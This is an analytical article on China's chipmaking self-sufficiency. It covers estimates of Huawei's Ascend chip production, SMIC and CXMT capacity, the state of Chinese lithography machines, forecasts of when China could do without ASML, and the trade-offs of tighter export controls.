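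Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI made the estimate by adding up the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei could obtain, because this memory is scarce in China.

| Ascend chips in 2026 | Memory they use |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 |
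| 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company |
| 80,000 | High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 |

The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which supports the total. The smuggling figures are much weaker, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. The 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. Nvidia's output in 2026 equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power.

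Many of Huawei's earlier chips used dies made by TSMC rather than by Chinese factories. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an estimate that Huawei had got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. At two dies a chip, that is enough for about 1.4 million chips, slightly more than analysts expected Huawei to ship in 2024 and 2025 combined. In 2026, Huawei depends much more on SMIC.

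Analysts disagree about whether SMIC can keep up with demand. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that limited capacity is the most immediate constraint on China's attempt to replace Nvidia. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

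Huawei's AI chips appear to need little of that capacity, by a rough calculation. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate contain 2.14 million dies. A wafer holds about 143 dies, of which 50 work at a 35% yield, so Huawei would need about 3,600 wafers a month. At a 10% yield, it would need 12,500. Either phones and other customers take most of SMIC's capacity, or SemiAnalysis's estimate is too high. The House investigators' finding that China's advanced logic capacity had grown only modestly since 2020 makes an overestimate more likely.

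Memory seems to be the tighter limit for Huawei. CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. China's high-bandwidth memory is about two generations behind the best. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. CXMT is doing better in ordinary memory. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation technology in September.

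### Where Chinese toolmakers already compete

China's semiconductor industry association has published the domestic share of Chinese factories' equipment purchases in 2025, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports:

| Step | Chinese suppliers' share |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | More than 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |
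| All equipment | 35% |

The total was about 10% three years earlier. The current total is well above the 23% by value that a South Korean newspaper reported this September, perhaps because the association counted machines and Chinese machines are cheaper. The shares cover factories of every kind, so they don't show how much of an advanced production line China could equip by itself.

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level advanced chips require, but they would probably be slower, and their makers could not quickly replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines. The memory maker YMTC is the best evidence that a factory can switch to Chinese tools. About half its equipment came from American suppliers before the 2022 controls, and it is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume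 Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

Sales have grown quickly too. Naura, which makes etching and deposition tools, had revenue of 27 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020. ACM Research, which specializes in cleaning tools, had revenue of $901 million in 2025 and forecast up to $1.18 billion for 2026. Chinese policy is likely to keep this growth going, because factories that add capacity must now buy at least half their equipment from domestic companies.

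People who run China's chip industry are less confident. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and a design-software company jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They had a reason to sound gloomy, because they were also asking for national consolidation. But according to AI Futures Project, Chinese companies make less than 1% of the photoresist China uses for DUV lithography, so a factory with only Chinese machines would still need Japanese chemicals.

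### Five lithography machines and a prototype

Chinese lithography announcements often treat a prototype as if it were a product. The table separates the two.

| Machine | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lithography for packaging | In commercial production |
| Dry DUV for 90-nanometre chips | On offer from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), with very few sales |
| Immersion DUV for 28-nanometre chips | About five machines, in factory trials |
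| EUV | Prototype that generates light but has made no chips |

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported on the immersion machines on 27 July 2026. The next day, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up linked to Huawei. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. It had delivered the first five by the end of July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

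Five machines are far from mass production. JP Morgan's analysts told clients that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, accuracy, speed and reliability "over thousands of wafer runs", and Aishengna has published no figures for any of these. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs forecasting contests, set the minimum for a high-volume immersion machine at 140 wafers an hour, while ASML's best machine processes 330. Even if Aishengna builds 20 machines in 2027, that would be less than a quarter of the 90 that China bought from ASML in 2024.

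Many critical components in the new machines still come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware, and supplier delays have limited production. SMEE claimed in November that over 90% of the key components in its own front-end machines were Chinese (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). The two claims concern different companies, and the last few components can be the hardest to replace. Japan could slow Aishengna down by restricting parts, but its current rules cover only parts specially designed for listed tools.

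China's EUV project is at a much earlier stage. Engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, partly with components from old ASML machines and help from former ASML employees. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

The light source is one of the main problems for Chinese EUV lithography. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt source, which, all else equal, would take about 40 times as long as ASML's to expose a wafer. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put the Langdao Silex source three to five years from mass production.

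### When could China do without ASML?

Recent forecasts differ partly because they describe different achievements.

| Forecaster | Reported | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale seven-nanometre production around 2035 | Large-scale five-nanometre production in the late 2030s |
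| UBS | September 2026 | High-volume production between 2028 and 2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |

A "pre-commercial" machine can be many years from being useful. ASML had EUV machines at that stage from 2006 to 2019. UBS also didn't say whether the immersion machines in its forecast could make seven-nanometre chips, which are much harder to make than 28-nanometre ones.

AI Futures Project based its forecast on how long ASML and the wider industry took. Thirty years passed between the first experimental DUV machine in 1988 and TSMC's seven-nanometre production in 2018. SMEE started in 2002, so the same pace would bring China to that point in 2032. Counting instead from the first DUV machine each company sold, in 1991 for ASML and 2011 for SMEE, gives 2038. A second method starts from China's 2025 prototype, which resembled ASML's models from 2007. ASML needed another 8 years to build a machine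 capable of seven nanometres, and it took 11 years until TSMC used one commercially, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China.

These baselines come from one company's history, and China could beat them. It knows which approaches failed, it can hire former ASML engineers or steal designs, and it has AI tools that ASML lacked. But ASML worked with Zeiss and Trumpf as suppliers and TSMC as a customer, while Chinese toolmakers have weaker suppliers and less experienced customers to test their machines.

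Chinese experts' goals suggest a date slightly earlier than the baseline. In an article, leading academics and executives proposed that China use only domestic tools to achieve stable 14-nanometre production and run a trial seven-nanometre line under the five-year plan that runs to 2030. If China met that goal on time, large-scale seven-nanometre production would follow in the early 2030s. The early 2030s seems a reasonable central estimate for immersion machines, but there is little basis for a precise EUV date.

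China may also reduce its need for advanced lithography. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic on top of each other, which fits more transistors into the same area without printing them any smaller. It expects to use stacking in phone chips first and in Ascend chips from 2030. Stacking requires machines that bond pieces of silicon together, and the leading suppliers are Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria. Export controls mostly don't cover these machines, so European governments could gain new leverage over Chinese chipmaking by restricting them as their leverage from lithography weakens.

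### If the technicians leave

The allies' hold on machines already in China could last only as long as those machines need foreign help. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the affected tools would all stop working within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew their support. ChinaTalk thinks this is too pessimistic about the factories' prospects, because most of the engineers who maintain the tools are Chinese. The toolmakers hire them locally or use subcontractors, and these engineers could keep doing the same work for the factories at higher pay. ASML flies in specialists only for some difficult repairs.

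Parts would be harder to replace than people. The Chinese company RSLaser might supply lasers, and unauthorised sellers already offer copies of many components. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories have prepared for a ban by using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. Zeiss lenses would be much harder to copy, though a factory could take some from a machine it was scrapping.

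The speed of the decline depends on how many machines break down each month and stay broken:

share still working after a year = (1 − monthly loss)^12

At a hypothetical loss of 5% a month, 54% of the machines would still work after a year, compared with only 7% at a loss of 20% a month. According to AI Futures Project, China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Without foreign support, even the 5% rate would disable 83 of them in a year, about four times as many as Aishengna hopes to build in 2027.

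American toolmakers have already stopped supporting China's advanced factories, yet SMIC has kept making seven-nanometre chips. This is some evidence that Chinese engineers can cope without that support, but they could still buy Japanese substitutes and never lost ASML's help with lithography. If SMIC's capacity is anywhere near SemiAnalysis's estimate, it could lose most of its scanners and still make all of Huawei's AI chips by making fewer phone chips. In that case, a servicing ban would hurt Chinese phone buyers long before it reduced China's computing power.

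### Do tighter controls speed up Chinese substitution?

ASML and other critics of the MATCH Act argue that a ban would give Chinese toolmakers the customers they have always lacked. Toolmakers improve a new machine by having a factory run thousands of wafers through it and report what goes wrong, but a factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to do this for a Chinese supplier. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no manufacturer had "ever dared to activate" a domestic lithography machine in its factory. SMIC began testing one only in 2025, after the US and Dutch governments had restricted what it could buy. The rise in Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic market, from about 10% to 35% in three years, also followed the American controls.

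Beijing wanted its own chipmaking tools long before the export controls. It made SMEE part of a state technology programme in 2002, renewed the lithography effort in 2008 and made EUV a national goal in 2015, four years before ASML's licence lapsed. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), Chinese industry observers say that substitution is now irreversible whether Washington tightens its controls or relaxes them. They presumably mean to discourage new controls, but if they are right, the allies would lose little by imposing a ban, because China would replace the machines anyway.

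China's ambition to make its own lithography tools led to almost no sales for two decades, though, because it did not create demand from factories. Controls probably do speed up substitution, at least by making factories cooperate, so the more useful question is whether delaying China is worth the faster substitution.

Suppose, as an invented example, that China would buy 90 ASML machines a year from 2027 and have its own equivalent in 2035. A ban would stop the purchases but lead China to start making its own machines in 2032, also at 90 a year. By the end of 2034 China would have 720 new machines without the ban and 270 with it, even though the ban would end its dependence on ASML three years early.

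Whether that is a good trade depends on when computing power matters most. If the next several years of AI development are decisive, as many supporters of the controls believe, it is very valuable for China to have 450 fewer machines. If the contest lasts for decades, the allies may regret losing their hold early and helping to create a competitor for ASML. But keeping China dependent is valuable only if the allies are willing to cut it off later, when it would have many more machines.

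The trade-off also varies by tool. In etching and deposition, Chinese companies are close enough to catching up that a ban may delay them only briefly. A ban on lithography machines should delay them longer. Selling those machines still carries a risk, because Chinese engineers can take them apart to learn how they work. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that China made its seven-nanometre chips on ASML machines it had stockpiled, so those chips are weak evidence that controls have already produced a Chinese alternative.

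The best way to tell the two explanations apart would be to compare tools that China can still buy freely with similar ones that it can't. Chinese suppliers should gain ground about equally in both groups if Beijing's policy drives substitution, but mainly among the restricted tools if export controls do.

Early evidence from bonding machines so far favours ASML's argument. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers provided roughly 27% of Besi's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter, so they bought more of a foreign tool while they could. But Naura introduced a competing machine only in March 2026, and the rule requiring Chinese factories to buy half their equipment domestically will make later comparisons harder. Data on individual factories' orders would help most, especially cases where a factory chose a Chinese tool when it could have bought a better foreign one.

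### Could ASML and Tokyo Electron drop American parts?

Washington's own control over the machines could also weaken if Dutch and Japanese companies stopped using American technology. There is little public sign of this so far, but the MATCH Act would give them more reason to try if it ended their home countries' exemption.

If ASML switched from Cymer's lasers to Gigaphoton's, Washington would be less able to block essential components for immersion machines, but ASML would still need control chips made without American equipment to escape American rules. Chinese factories with mostly domestic tools might one day supply those chips, so China's replacement of foreign tools could end up helping European companies avoid the rules. However, few European toolmakers would want to depend on China for such parts. EUV machines are unlikely to escape the rules soon because they can't work without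 Cymer's light source.

A redesign could also take too long. If ASML began to redesign its immersion machines in 2027 and took five years, it would finish in 2032, after the date by which UBS expects China to produce its own in volume. ASML could spend heavily to escape American rules on sales to China, and Chinese factories might no longer need its machines by the time it finished. A redesign would make more sense as protection against future American demands unrelated to China. If it succeeded, the United States would lose its legal claim to the machines, but ASML would still need a Dutch licence to export them.
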